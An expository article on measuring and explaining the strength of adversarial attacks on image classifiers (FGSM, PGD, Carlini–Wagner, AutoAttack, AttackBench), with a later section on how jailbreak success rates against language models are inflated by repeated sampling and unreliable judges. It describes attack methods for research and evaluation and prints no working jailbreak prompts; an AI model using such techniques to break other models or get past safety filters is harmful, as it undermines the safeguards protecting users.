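# Why some adversarial attacks are stronger than others, and how far mathematics explains it

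## What an adversarial attack is and what has not been explained

An adversarial attack is a procedure that searches for a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model make a mistake. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Most research concerns image classifiers, where the change can be too faint for a person to notice. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues altered a handful of ordinary photographs in this way, and AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every one an ostrich.

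Engineers usually measure how well a model resists attacks by running one against it. The result is the model's robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still classifies correctly under attack. The measured figure is only an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack leaves it far too high. Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then broke it on 100% of the images they tried by finding adversarial examples that the older attacks had missed.

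Researchers have published many adversarial attacks since 2013, usually with experiments in which the newest attack outperforms earlier ones. The experiments do not show why it is stronger, which is a mathematical question.

### Classifiers, losses and budgets

A classifier takes an input x and returns one of several classes. For an image, x is the list of pixel values, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. A neural network computes one score for each class, the logits z₁, z₂ and so on, and returns the class with the highest. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

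pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The cross-entropy loss L(x, y) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to class y for the image x. If y is the correct class, a high loss means that the network gives the correct class a low probability. The input gradient ∇L(x, y) gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel brightens. An attack uses this gradient and holds the network's parameters fixed, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters.

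A classifier with two pixels, a and b, and two classes illustrates this. Its logits are z₁ = 4a + b and z₂ = a + 3b. At a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the logits are 2.6 and 2.3, so the classifier returns class 1, which we assume is correct. Softmax gives class 1 a probability of 0.574, and the loss is 0.554. The input gradient is (−1.28, 0.85), so the loss rises as a falls and as b rises. Subtracting 0.1 from a and adding 0.1 to b changes the logits to 2.3 and 2.5, raises the loss to 0.798, and makes the classifier return class 2. The opposite change, which is the same size, widens class 1's logit lead from 0.3 to 0.8.

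The perturbation, δ, is the change added to the input, and its size depends on the norm used to measure it. For δ = (−0.1, 0.1), the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, is 0.2; the L2 norm, the Euclidean length, is about 0.141; and the L∞ norm, the largest absolute change, is 0.1. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size allowed. An L∞ budget lets every pixel change by up to ε at once, whereas an L2 budget allows large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. None of these norms matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner concede, but nearly all the attacks below use L2 or L∞.

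### The two problems

An attack can try to solve either of two optimisation problems. A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for the most damaging perturbation of that size:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A minimum-norm attack takes the error as given and looks for the smallest perturbation that causes it:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the classifier returning a class other than y for x + δ

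In both, x + δ must remain a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1. Both also have a targeted form, in which the attacker wants a particular wrong class t rather than any error.

An exact answer to the minimum-norm problem would tell us, for every budget, whether an error exists. In the two-pixel case, the lead of class 1 is 3a − 2b, which starts at 0.3. The smallest perturbation that brings the classes level has size 0.06 in L∞ and 0.083 in L2, so an L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.05 must fail, and one with a budget of 0.1 can succeed. For a deep network, we usually can't calculate these sizes from a formula. The loss has many separate peaks, and the attacks in use are approximate methods that may stop at the wrong one.

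### The attacks in order of date

All but one of the attacks below are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has access to the model's parameters and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs.

Szegedy and colleagues posed the minimum-norm problem in its targeted form and, because it is hard to solve directly, replaced it with a penalised one:

minimise c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t)

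The constant c sets how heavily the attack penalises distortion, and the attack searches over c for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. It is called L-BFGS after the general-purpose optimisation algorithm it uses. The method would be exact for a convex loss, but a neural network's loss is not convex, so the result is approximate. The attack was compared with random noise, not with another attack. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adversarial examples with a typical distortion of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of small classifiers to 0%, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times stronger, left accuracy at 51%.

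A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-line attack for the fixed-budget problem in the L∞ norm, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Every pixel moves by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient, as the two pixels did above. The rule follows from treating the loss as linear around x. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the attack raised the error rate of a shallow softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network, a deeper design, to 89.4%. Its claimed advantage over L-BFGS was speed, because one gradient computation replaces a long optimisation. This made it practical to train models on adversarial examples.

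Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, went back to minimum-norm perturbations. For two classes, with a classifier that decides by the sign of a function f, each step is

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − f(xₙ) ∇f(xₙ) / ‖∇f(xₙ)‖₂²

DeepFool makes a linear approximation of the classifier and takes the shortest step to that approximation's decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the two classes tie. It repeats this until the label changes. With more than two classes, each step heads for the nearest of the linearised boundaries. The DeepFool paper reports average L2 perturbations for six networks, each as a fraction of the image's own L2 length. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, the average was 0.20 for DeepFool, 0.25 for L-BFGS and 1.0 for FGSM, and DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image against more than four seconds for L-BFGS. For GoogLeNet, a much larger network,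 on ImageNet photographs, the gap between DeepFool and FGSM was proportionally wider, at 0.0019 against 0.047. The paper states that the method is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

Repeating the FGSM step was the next idea. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps in place of one large one:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇L(xₙ, y)))

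Clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. The test used a step size α of one unit on the 0–255 pixel scale, with the number of steps chosen by rule of thumb. It covered all 50,000 ImageNet validation images on one network, Inception v3. FGSM halved the network's accuracy at the smallest ε, but the attack barely grew stronger until ε reached 32. Iterative FGSM, also called the basic iterative method, produced better adversarial images than FGSM for every ε below 48.

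A month after that came the attack of Carlini and Wagner. Its L2 version has the same shape as the 2013 objective, with a different second term:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, −κ)

The new term is a margin loss, which compares the logit of the target class t with the highest of the other logits, and κ sets how far the target's logit must exceed that one. They found it by trial, running seven candidate objectives with three ways of keeping pixels in range on 1,000 test cases and keeping the best. By their account, the best and worst objectives differed by a factor of three in quality, and the worst was cross-entropy, the loss used in the earlier attacks. In their table, however, cross-entropy succeeded on every case, while three of the other candidates did not. They attributed the poor results of two objectives to a gradient that almost vanishes near the original image, but they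 gave this explanation alongside the measurements, and it covers only part of the table. With the easiest target class for each image, the attack's mean L2 perturbation was 1.36 on MNIST, compared with 2.11 for DeepFool, and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard fixed-budget attack:

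xₙ₊₁ = Π(xₙ + α · sign(∇L(xₙ, y))), from a random starting point within the budget

Π moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. In the L∞ norm this is clipping, so PGD is the same as iterative FGSM apart from the random start, but the evidence was new. For each of five test images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points until the loss stopped rising, and the final losses fell in a narrow band with no outliers. They conjectured that no first-order attack, which uses gradients but no second derivatives, would find much higher losses than PGD does. They called PGD a "universal" adversary among such attacks, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

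The claim did not hold up well as a guide to practice. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. Their Auto-PGD adds some momentum to an ordinary PGD step, whose result is uₙ here, and halves the step size when progress stalls:

xₙ₊₁ = Π(xₙ + 0.75(uₙ − xₙ) + 0.25(xₙ − xₙ₋₁))

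AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy and one with a rescaled margin loss, with two existing attacks: FAB, which seeks minimal perturbations, and Square Attack, which is the only black-box method of the four. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. This is strong evidence that the original evaluations overestimated robustness, but weaker evidence about the attacks themselves, since each team had chosen its own attack and settings. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test, not as the ultimate attack. By 2022 RobustBench, a public leaderboard, listed more than 120 defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, alongside the best known accuracy for each, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically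 Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

### The missing explanation

In June 2020, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues objected in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* that researchers show each new attack to be superior "by mostly empirical means", while a mathematical explanation of why it is better "remains lacking". They then analysed the losses behind three of the attacks.

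The derivations of FGSM and DeepFool are exact only for linear models. Carlini and Wagner chose their attack's objective function by experiment and partly explained why it did well. Mądry and colleagues offered a conjecture, which they supported by running their attack from many random starting points. None of this work proves that one attack is stronger than another on the kind of network people actually attack.

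A large literature addresses a related question, why adversarial examples exist at all. Szegedy and colleagues described them as pockets in the input space that random sampling rarely hits. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to the largely linear behaviour of networks. A widely accepted later theory attributes them to non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that help predict the label but that a tiny change can disturb. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) objects that some adversarial examples do not directly use such features, and argues that evaluations should separate these from the ones that do. Another proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its internal representation has dimensions, so that activating one disturbs others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*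 (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that this may be the main cause, and says the field has "no consensus on the fundamental mechanism".

Explaining why adversarial examples exist would not by itself show which attacks are stronger. For a given model, input, budget and norm, every attack has the same set of adversarial examples to find, and attacks differ in how well they find them. A theory of why the examples exist is relevant to attack strength when it also predicts the direction of the best perturbation. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) predicts that attacks should align with optimal perturbations derived from the arrangement of the features. FGSM grew out of the linear theory, but an attack's success is poor evidence for the theory that inspired it. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, notes that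 FGSM is still widely used even though researchers question the linear assumption.

An explanation that answers the 2020 complaint would have to start from explicit assumptions about the model, for instance that its loss is close to linear within the budget, and prove from them that one attack is at least as strong as another. This could mean that attack A reaches at least as high a loss as attack B at equal ε, or that A causes an error with a perturbation no larger than B's. Someone would then have to check that trained networks satisfy the assumptions at the budgets people use.

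The two-pixel classifier easily passes the first two tests. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, the sign step cuts class 1's lead by 0.5, while a step along the gradient itself, scaled so that its larger entry is 0.1, cuts it by only 0.43. We can derive the general inequality that the gradient step never cuts the lead by more than the sign step on any linear two-class classifier. The two-pixel classifier fails the third test because deep networks are not linear.

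*Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks* (Dou, Osher and Wang, 2018) has a different limitation: its theorem compares FGSM only with leaving the image alone, not with any other attack. The paper studies networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. If ε is so small that no unit's input changes sign during the attack, the network up to its softmax behaves as a linear map over that step, and the paper proves that FGSM then cannot lower the loss: L(x, y) ≤ L(x′, y). This does not guarantee an error, since the loss can rise without the label changing, although the paper describes the result as showing that FGSM "can fool any" such network. The condition on ε is also severe. The paper gives a formula for how small ε must be, and the permitted value shrinks towards zero if even one of the many thousands of units in a large network is close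 to its threshold.

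## What it means for one attack to be stronger than another

To prove that one attack is stronger than another, we first have to define "stronger". Researchers use several measures, and which of two attacks is stronger can depend on the measure.

### Five measures of strength

The success rate at a fixed budget is the share of correctly classified inputs on which an attack finds an error within ε. Papers on minimum-norm attacks more often report the median distance over all inputs, where the distance for an input is the size of the smallest error-causing perturbation the attack finds.

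Attacks can also be compared by their number of queries and their running time. A query is one run of the model, either forwards to get an output or backwards to get a gradient. An attack that makes more queries doesn't always take longer. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) reports both measures for a large set of attacks. On CIFAR-10 in the L2 norm, Auto-PGD made about 1,530 queries per image and DDN, a minimum-norm attack, made about 2,000, but Auto-PGD took 709 seconds and DDN took 278.

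Attacks also differ in the confidence of the error, the probability the model gives to the wrong class. A minimum-norm attack looks for a point just across the decision boundary, where this confidence is lowest. On the two-pixel classifier, the smallest L∞ perturbation gives each class a probability of 0.5, whereas a fixed-budget attack with ε = 0.1 gives class 2 a probability of 0.55. A more confident error generally requires a larger perturbation, so an attack has to optimise one and constrain the other.

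The measures can disagree about which attack is stronger. For example, on four inputs, attack A might find distances of 1, 1, 5 and 5, while attack B finds 2, 2, 2 and 6.

| Measure | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at ε = 1 | 50% | 0% | A |
| Success rate at ε = 2 | 50% | 75% | B |
| Success rate at ε = 5 | 100% | 75% | A |
| Median distance | 3 | 2 | B |
| Mean distance | 3 | 3 | Neither |
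| Inputs with the smaller distance | 3 | 1 | A |

The two attacks swap rank twice as the budget grows, so a paper that reports results at a single budget could correctly rank either one first.

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, ranked attacks on MNIST by the perturbation each needed to push a model's accuracy below 1%. DeepFool cut accuracy steeply with almost no perturbation, and was plainly one of the best L2 attacks on a plot of accuracy against perturbation budget. But it never got accuracy below 1%, so its required budget counted as infinite and it ranked 136th out of 192. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that this "race to 0 % accuracy" is a crude way to compare attacks.

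### Dominance

Attack A dominates attack B if A's distance is no larger than B's on every input and smaller on at least one. A can then break every input that B can break within the same budget ε, so A's success rate is at least as high at every ε. A's median and mean distances are also no larger than B's.

Dominance is only a partial order, so it leaves some pairs of attacks unranked. In the example, A finds the smaller distance on the first, second and fourth inputs and B finds it on the third, so neither dominates. Ranking each pair by which attack finds the smaller distance on more inputs doesn't solve the problem, because the rankings can form a cycle. If three attacks find distances of (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) on three inputs, the first beats the second on two inputs, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two.

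Dominance also requires more than a better success rate at every budget. Suppose one attack has distances 1 and 2 on two inputs, and another has distances 2 and 1 on the same inputs. Their success rates are equal at every ε, but each attack is better on one of the inputs. An evaluation that publishes only success rates therefore can't establish dominance, which depends on the distance for each input.

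Running every attack in a collection and keeping the smallest distance on each input gives an ensemble that no attack in the collection can beat on distance. For A and B, this ensemble has distances of 1, 1, 2 and 5, but it takes as much computation as both attacks together. If we compare attacks on computation as well as distance, the ensemble no longer dominates its members, and even fewer pairs of attacks can be ranked.

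Attacks are also hard to compare because they differ in what the attacker knows. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) applies order theory to this knowledge. In its framework, one kind of information dominates another if an attacker who has the first can efficiently compute the second. A model's parameters dominate its class scores, and the scores dominate the label, since the label is the class with the highest score. But neither a model's training data nor a fresh sample from the same source dominates the other. When two attacks rely on different information, a difference in success rate may come from the information rather than the search method.

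### A score over all budgets

Since few attacks dominate each other, anyone who wants a full ranking has to decide how to weigh the budgets. Cinà and colleagues give them equal weight up to a limit. Their benchmark scores an attack a on one model by its optimality:

optimality(a) = ∫₀^ε₀ [ρ(0) − ρₐ(ε)] dε / ∫₀^ε₀ [ρ(0) − ρ\*(ε)] dε

Here ρₐ(ε) is the model's robust accuracy under attack a with budget ε, and ρ(0) is its accuracy on unaltered images. ρ\*(ε) is the robust accuracy under the ensemble of all attacks in the benchmark, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the ensemble reduces accuracy to zero. The score is the total accuracy the attack removes over budgets from 0 to ε₀, divided by the total the ensemble removes. A score of 100% means the attack matches the best results in the benchmark, which may still fall short of the true optimum.

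In the four-input example, the ensemble breaks the last input at 5, so ε₀ = 5. An input that an attack breaks at distance d contributes 5 − d to the area, or nothing if d is above 5. We can leave out the division by the number of inputs because it cancels in the ratio. The areas are 4 + 4 + 3 + 0 = 11 for the ensemble, 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 8 for A, and 3 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 9 for B. A's optimality is therefore 8/11, or about 0.73, and B's is 9/11, or about 0.82. B scores higher even though the mean distances are equal, because any distance above ε₀ counts as ε₀, so B's distance of 6 counts as 5.

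Under this definition, a third attack can reverse the ranking of the other two. Suppose attack C finds distances of 6, 6, 6 and 2. The ensemble's distances become 1, 1, 2 and 2, and ε₀ falls to 2. A's score rises to 1 and B's falls to 0. With thousands of images we should expect much smaller changes, but ε₀ still depends on the single hardest image.

The benchmark covers 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the attack inventors' own code. Cinà and colleagues ran them on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, most of which had some defence. They report 815 experiments, but the paper's breakdown (510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet) adds up to 650.

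Every attack gets 2,000 queries per image, enough for about 1,000 steps of a typical method. Once an attack has used them up, the software returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but can't improve. The software also records the best perturbation found, since some implementations return the last one even when an earlier one was better. To get distances from a fixed-budget attack, the benchmark runs it at ten values of ε, narrowing in on the smallest that works, and all ten runs share the 2,000 queries.

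These rules make the comparison fair in one sense, but they favour attacks that converge quickly. The usual implementations of the Carlini and Wagner attack take about 10,000 steps and repeat the whole run several times to find the constant c. The benchmark limited the attack to 2,000 queries in total, and two of the L∞ versions scored only 62.5% on CIFAR-10. That is a good reason not to use the attack with so few queries, but it might rank differently with more. Cinà and colleagues also left all other settings at their defaults, so a low score may reflect a badly chosen default.

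The rankings, averaged over models, depend on the norm. In L0, which counts how many values change, σ-zero came first on both datasets, with 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. DDN came first in L2 on both, though it tied with Auto-PGD at 92.9% on CIFAR-10. A version of Auto-PGD that tries several target classes led in L∞, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. In L1, PDPGD led on CIFAR-10 with 93.2%, and Auto-PGD led on ImageNet by less than a percentage point while taking about three times as long. Many of these gaps are small. In L∞ on CIFAR-10, for example, ordinary Auto-PGD scored 97.5%, a tenth of a point behind the leader.

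The gaps between different implementations of the same attack can be much larger. In L1 on CIFAR-10, the original code for Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. The difference came from the number of random starting points. ART uses five instead of one, so it runs out of queries before its search over ε reaches the smaller budgets. On ImageNet, the original code scored only 36.2% in L2 and 39.1% in L∞, against 95.9% and 97% for the version in another library, AdvLib. Cinà and colleagues point out that these two versions use different loss functions by default, but they don't report a test that changes only the loss. Some versions of FAB and the Carlini and Wagner attack also make two backward passes where one would do, which leaves them fewer steps.

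Cinà and colleagues count five programming errors in the attack code and list three. One attack crashes if its starting points don't all fool the model, a version of DeepFool fails on certain labels, and a version of an attack called FMN crashes when it tries to read data that isn't there. The poor defaults are more worrying than a crash, because the attack finishes normally and makes the model look more robust than it is, with no sign that anything is wrong. When a paper reports that a new attack beats an old one by a few points, the choice of library for the old attack could easily account for the difference.

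### Which parts matter, and whether rankings carry over

Published attacks differ from each other in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell which difference makes one of them stronger. Sheatsley and colleagues dealt with this by taking known attacks apart and recombining the pieces. They used:

- four loss functions
- three ways of weighting the pixels by their influence on the classes
- three norms
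- four optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into steps
- a random starting point or none
- a change of variables that keeps pixels in range, or none

This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, of which only eight were already known.

They compared each attack with a bound that they call the Pareto Ensemble Attack. At every budget, this takes the results of whichever attack lowers the model's accuracy most, and an attack ranks higher the smaller the area between its accuracy curve and the bound. The bound is looser than the ensemble in AttackBench, which can use a different attack for each image. For attacks with distances (1, 2) and (2, 1), the AttackBench ensemble breaks both inputs at ε = 1, whereas the Pareto bound breaks only one. The budget could also include computing time:

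budget = ‖δ‖ + θ · time

The weight θ ran from 0, which ignores time, to 2. None of the 576 attacks was best at every budget.

Many of the new combinations beat the attacks they came from. On MNIST, the best L2 combination brought accuracy below 1% with half the perturbation that the Carlini and Wagner attack needed. That attack ranked 69th among the 192 L2 attacks. The best L∞ combination needed a perturbation of 0.22, compared with 0.29 for PGD, which ranked 49th among the 192 L∞ attacks.

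To find out which parts were responsible, Sheatsley and colleagues tested 1,690 statements of the form "this choice is better than that one under this condition". About 90% of them passed a strict test of statistical significance. The change of variables introduced by Carlini and Wagner made attacks worse in all 86 significant comparisons that involved it. Random starting points helped in 51 of 83. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel, was the better choice in half of the 503 comparisons between optimisers, and plain gradient steps were better in a third. In the comparisons of loss functions, lowering the correct class's logit was the better choice more often than cross-entropy or the Carlini and Wagner loss.

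The result for Adam is hard to reconcile with AttackBench, where the top attacks use Adam or momentum only occasionally. Most of them rescale the gradient, so that its length doesn't determine the step size, and shrink the step over time. But the two studies answer different questions. Sheatsley and colleagues changed the optimiser and kept the other parts fixed, whereas AttackBench compares finished attacks whose parts all differ. The study by Sheatsley and colleagues is better evidence that a component causes an improvement, at least on the models they used.

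A component that helps an attack on one model may not help on another. Sheatsley and colleagues used seven datasets, including images, network traffic and malware, and measured how well the ranking of attacks on one predicted the ranking on another. In the L∞ norm, rankings on MNIST carried over almost perfectly to Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images with the same format. Rankings on CIFAR-10 didn't carry over to any other dataset in any norm. Rankings also didn't carry over between norms, especially between L0 and L∞.

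Training a model to resist attacks could also change which attacks are strongest. Sheatsley and colleagues took the ten best L2 attacks on an ordinary MNIST model and ran them on one trained on adversarial examples. Their median rank fell to 445th out of 576, worse than the median of around 288th expected for ten attacks picked at random. Only 334 of the 1,690 tested statements changed by ten percentage points or more between ordinary and robust models, but those changes were evidently enough to reorder the top attacks. An explanation of why one attack beats another therefore has to include properties of the model as well as the attack's design.

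### AutoAttack and the value of an ensemble

An evaluator who doesn't know which attack works best on a new model can run several. AutoAttack runs four in a fixed order: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD aimed at particular wrong classes, FAB and Square Attack. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so an image counts toward the model's robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. Adding another attack can lower the measured robust accuracy but never raise it.

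In 2020, Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to lower nearly all the robustness figures they checked. They noted that even teams who had tried to follow published guidelines for testing defences had tested them incorrectly. They blamed the need to tune attacks by hand for each new defence, and the habit of relying on PGD or weaker versions of it. They also warned against judging an attack by its number of iterations, because the loss under PGD typically stops rising after a few. AutoAttack has no settings for the evaluator to choose, which removes one way of making a defence look good, deliberately or by accident.

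AutoAttack has since become the standard test. In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues called it the most widely used evaluation framework in 2025. To measure how much each of its parts contributes, they ran shortened versions against four defended models, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives their L∞ results for two of the models, without random starting points. The first is a WideResNet trained on adversarial examples. The second relies on gradient masking, which makes its gradients useless to an attack but does not remove nearby adversarial examples.

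| Attacks in the sequence | Success on WideResNet | Queries | Success on masking model | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% | 142 |
| + targeted Auto-PGD | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% | 629 |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% | 1,267 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% | 1,818 |

On the WideResNet, the first two attacks did as well as all four and used about a fifth of the queries. The same was true, to within about 0.2 percentage points, for the other two models without gradient masking. Random starting points also made little difference. On the model with gradient masking, however, Square Attack raised the success rate by about 11 percentage points, because it doesn't use gradients.

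Melis and colleagues question whether the last two attacks, FAB and Square Attack, are worth running on ordinary robust models. Their doubt seems right for a model already known not to mask its gradients. But an evaluator usually doesn't know this in advance, and Square Attack is included partly to detect masking. The study had only one masking model, so we also can't say how often Square Attack would be needed. The case for including FAB is weaker, since it added almost nothing on any of the four models.

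Sheatsley and colleagues observe that AutoAttack, a fixed list of attacks, may fail against a defence that an expert could break with an attack designed for that defence.

### Success rates for language models

All of these comparisons rely on a clear test of success, which is whether an image gets the correct label, and on a norm that measures how much the attack changed the image. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that attacks on language models lack both. These attacks usually aim for a jailbreak, in which a model complies with a harmful request that it should refuse. The model answers in free text, and people can disagree about whether that text is harmful. Researchers also usually let the attacker write any input, so there is no budget ε. Without a distance for each input, we can't define dominance as we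 did for images.

Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues point out that these judges are less reliable than people, that many of them count any answer other than a refusal as a success, and that an attack can fool the judge as well as the model. If a defence filters its answers with the same judge or a similar model, it will look almost perfectly safe, even when the judge is wrong.

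*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out when two success rates can support a claim that one attack is better. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and the estimates must be accurate. The paper's main example of a comparison that fails the first requirement comes from Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own jailbreak method and 0.31 for an established rival on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The rival had one response per request, while the new method had 392. A scoring model picked one of the 392, and the request counted as a success if that response succeeded.

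The number of attempts can easily produce a gap like this. If a single response succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, the probability of at least one success in K independent attempts is 0.98, so an attack that rarely works on a single attempt appears to work almost every time. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also giving the attack being compared 392 attempts. AttackBench applies the same principle by giving all attacks the same query budget.

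Counting the best of many attempts can also separate two systems that have the same success rate on a single attempt. Suppose one system always complies with 20% of requests and never with the rest, while another complies with every request 20% of the time. Both have a success rate of 0.2 on one attempt, but on the best of 49 attempts the first stays at 0.2 and the second rises to almost 1. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this when they varied how randomly Llama 2 chose its words. The success rate on one attempt stayed near 0.2 for most settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose with the randomness because more requests had a small chance of succeeding.

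The same effect can make an elaborate attack look better than it is. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts per request, and the best reached a success rate of 0.88 on a small version of Llama 2. Their baseline, a single attempt with the unaltered request, reached 0.31. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unaltered requests 50 attempts at a high randomness setting, the rate was 0.83. Most of the apparent advantage over the baseline disappeared, and the remaining gap of 0.05 is hard to interpret because the two teams used different judges.

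Even with equal attempts, errors by the judge can distort the comparison. If α is the true success rate on one attempt, the expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose two systems both have α = 0.5. On the first, the judge recognises 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures, and on the second it recognises 90% and miscounts 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. The same can happen with two attacks on one system, for instance if one of them tends to produce garbled answers that the judge mistakes for compliance. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack, which jailbreak studies rarely do.

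The choice of requests also matters, because a high success rate on harmless or borderline requests mostly shows that the model answers ordinary questions. Chu and colleagues' set of 160 supposedly harmful requests includes one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests in the set's political activities category would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.

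Some attacks are hard to compare even with better statistics. Many of the most important language models are available only through their developers' services, and Rando and colleagues note that developers often change the models without notice, sometimes to block newly published attacks. Two teams that test the same named model a few months apart may therefore be attacking different systems, and they have no way to check.

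## Local linearity and the single gradient step

There is one case in which we can say exactly which attack is strongest: when the loss is a linear function of the input. Write g for the input gradient ∇L(x, y) and n for the number of pixel values in the image. Under a linear loss, a perturbation δ changes the loss by exactly

g · δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

so a fixed-budget attack only has to make this sum as large as ε allows. The derivation ignores the requirement that pixels stay between 0 and 1.

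### The best step on a linear loss

An L∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so the term gᵢδᵢ can be at most ε|gᵢ|, which it reaches when δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). Doing this for every pixel gives

best δ = ε · sign(g), with gain ε‖g‖₁

which is the FGSM step. Under an L2 budget, the pixels share one allowance. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives g · δ ≤ ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality only when δ points along g, so

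best δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, with gain ε‖g‖₂

Under an L1 budget, the best choice is to spend everything on the pixel with the largest |gᵢ|.

Mathematicians call this a dual-norm argument. The dual norm of g is the largest value that g · δ can take over all perturbations δ of size 1, so the best possible gain is ε times the dual norm of g. L1 and L∞ are each other's duals, and L2 is its own. The argument doesn't depend on how an attack searches, so no attack, including those not yet invented, can beat FGSM in L∞ on a linear loss, though it can tie.

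The two-pixel classifier has a lead of 3a − 2b, which the attacker wants to cut, so here we can take g = (−3, 2). With a budget of 0.1, the best perturbations are:

| Norm | Best perturbation | Cut in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.5 |
| L2 | (−0.083, 0.055) | 0.361 |
| L1 | (−0.1, 0) | 0.3 |

The sign step and the gradient step are each best only in their own norm. If we shrink the sign step to an L2 length of 0.1, it cuts the lead by 0.354, slightly less than the gradient step does. The same argument solves the minimum-norm problem. The smallest perturbation that brings the classes level has a size equal to the lead divided by the dual norm of g. For this classifier, that gives the distances stated earlier, 0.3/5 = 0.06 and 0.3/√13 ≈ 0.083.

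Goodfellow and colleagues tested the exact case on logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, which they trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The cross-entropy loss isn't linear even for this model, but with two classes it depends only on the lead and falls as the lead grows, so the perturbation that cuts the lead most also raises the loss most. Goodfellow and colleagues also pointed out that if the weights have average size m and the image has n pixels, the sign step changes the model's output by εmn. The change therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε.

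When a linear classifier has three or more classes, FGSM is no longer guaranteed to find the worst perturbation of a given size. The loss then depends on the correct class's lead over each of the other classes, and usually no single perturbation reduces all of these leads as much as possible.

### How much curvature leaves to a stronger attack

The loss of a deep network bends as the input moves. If it has second derivatives, we can add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

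L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

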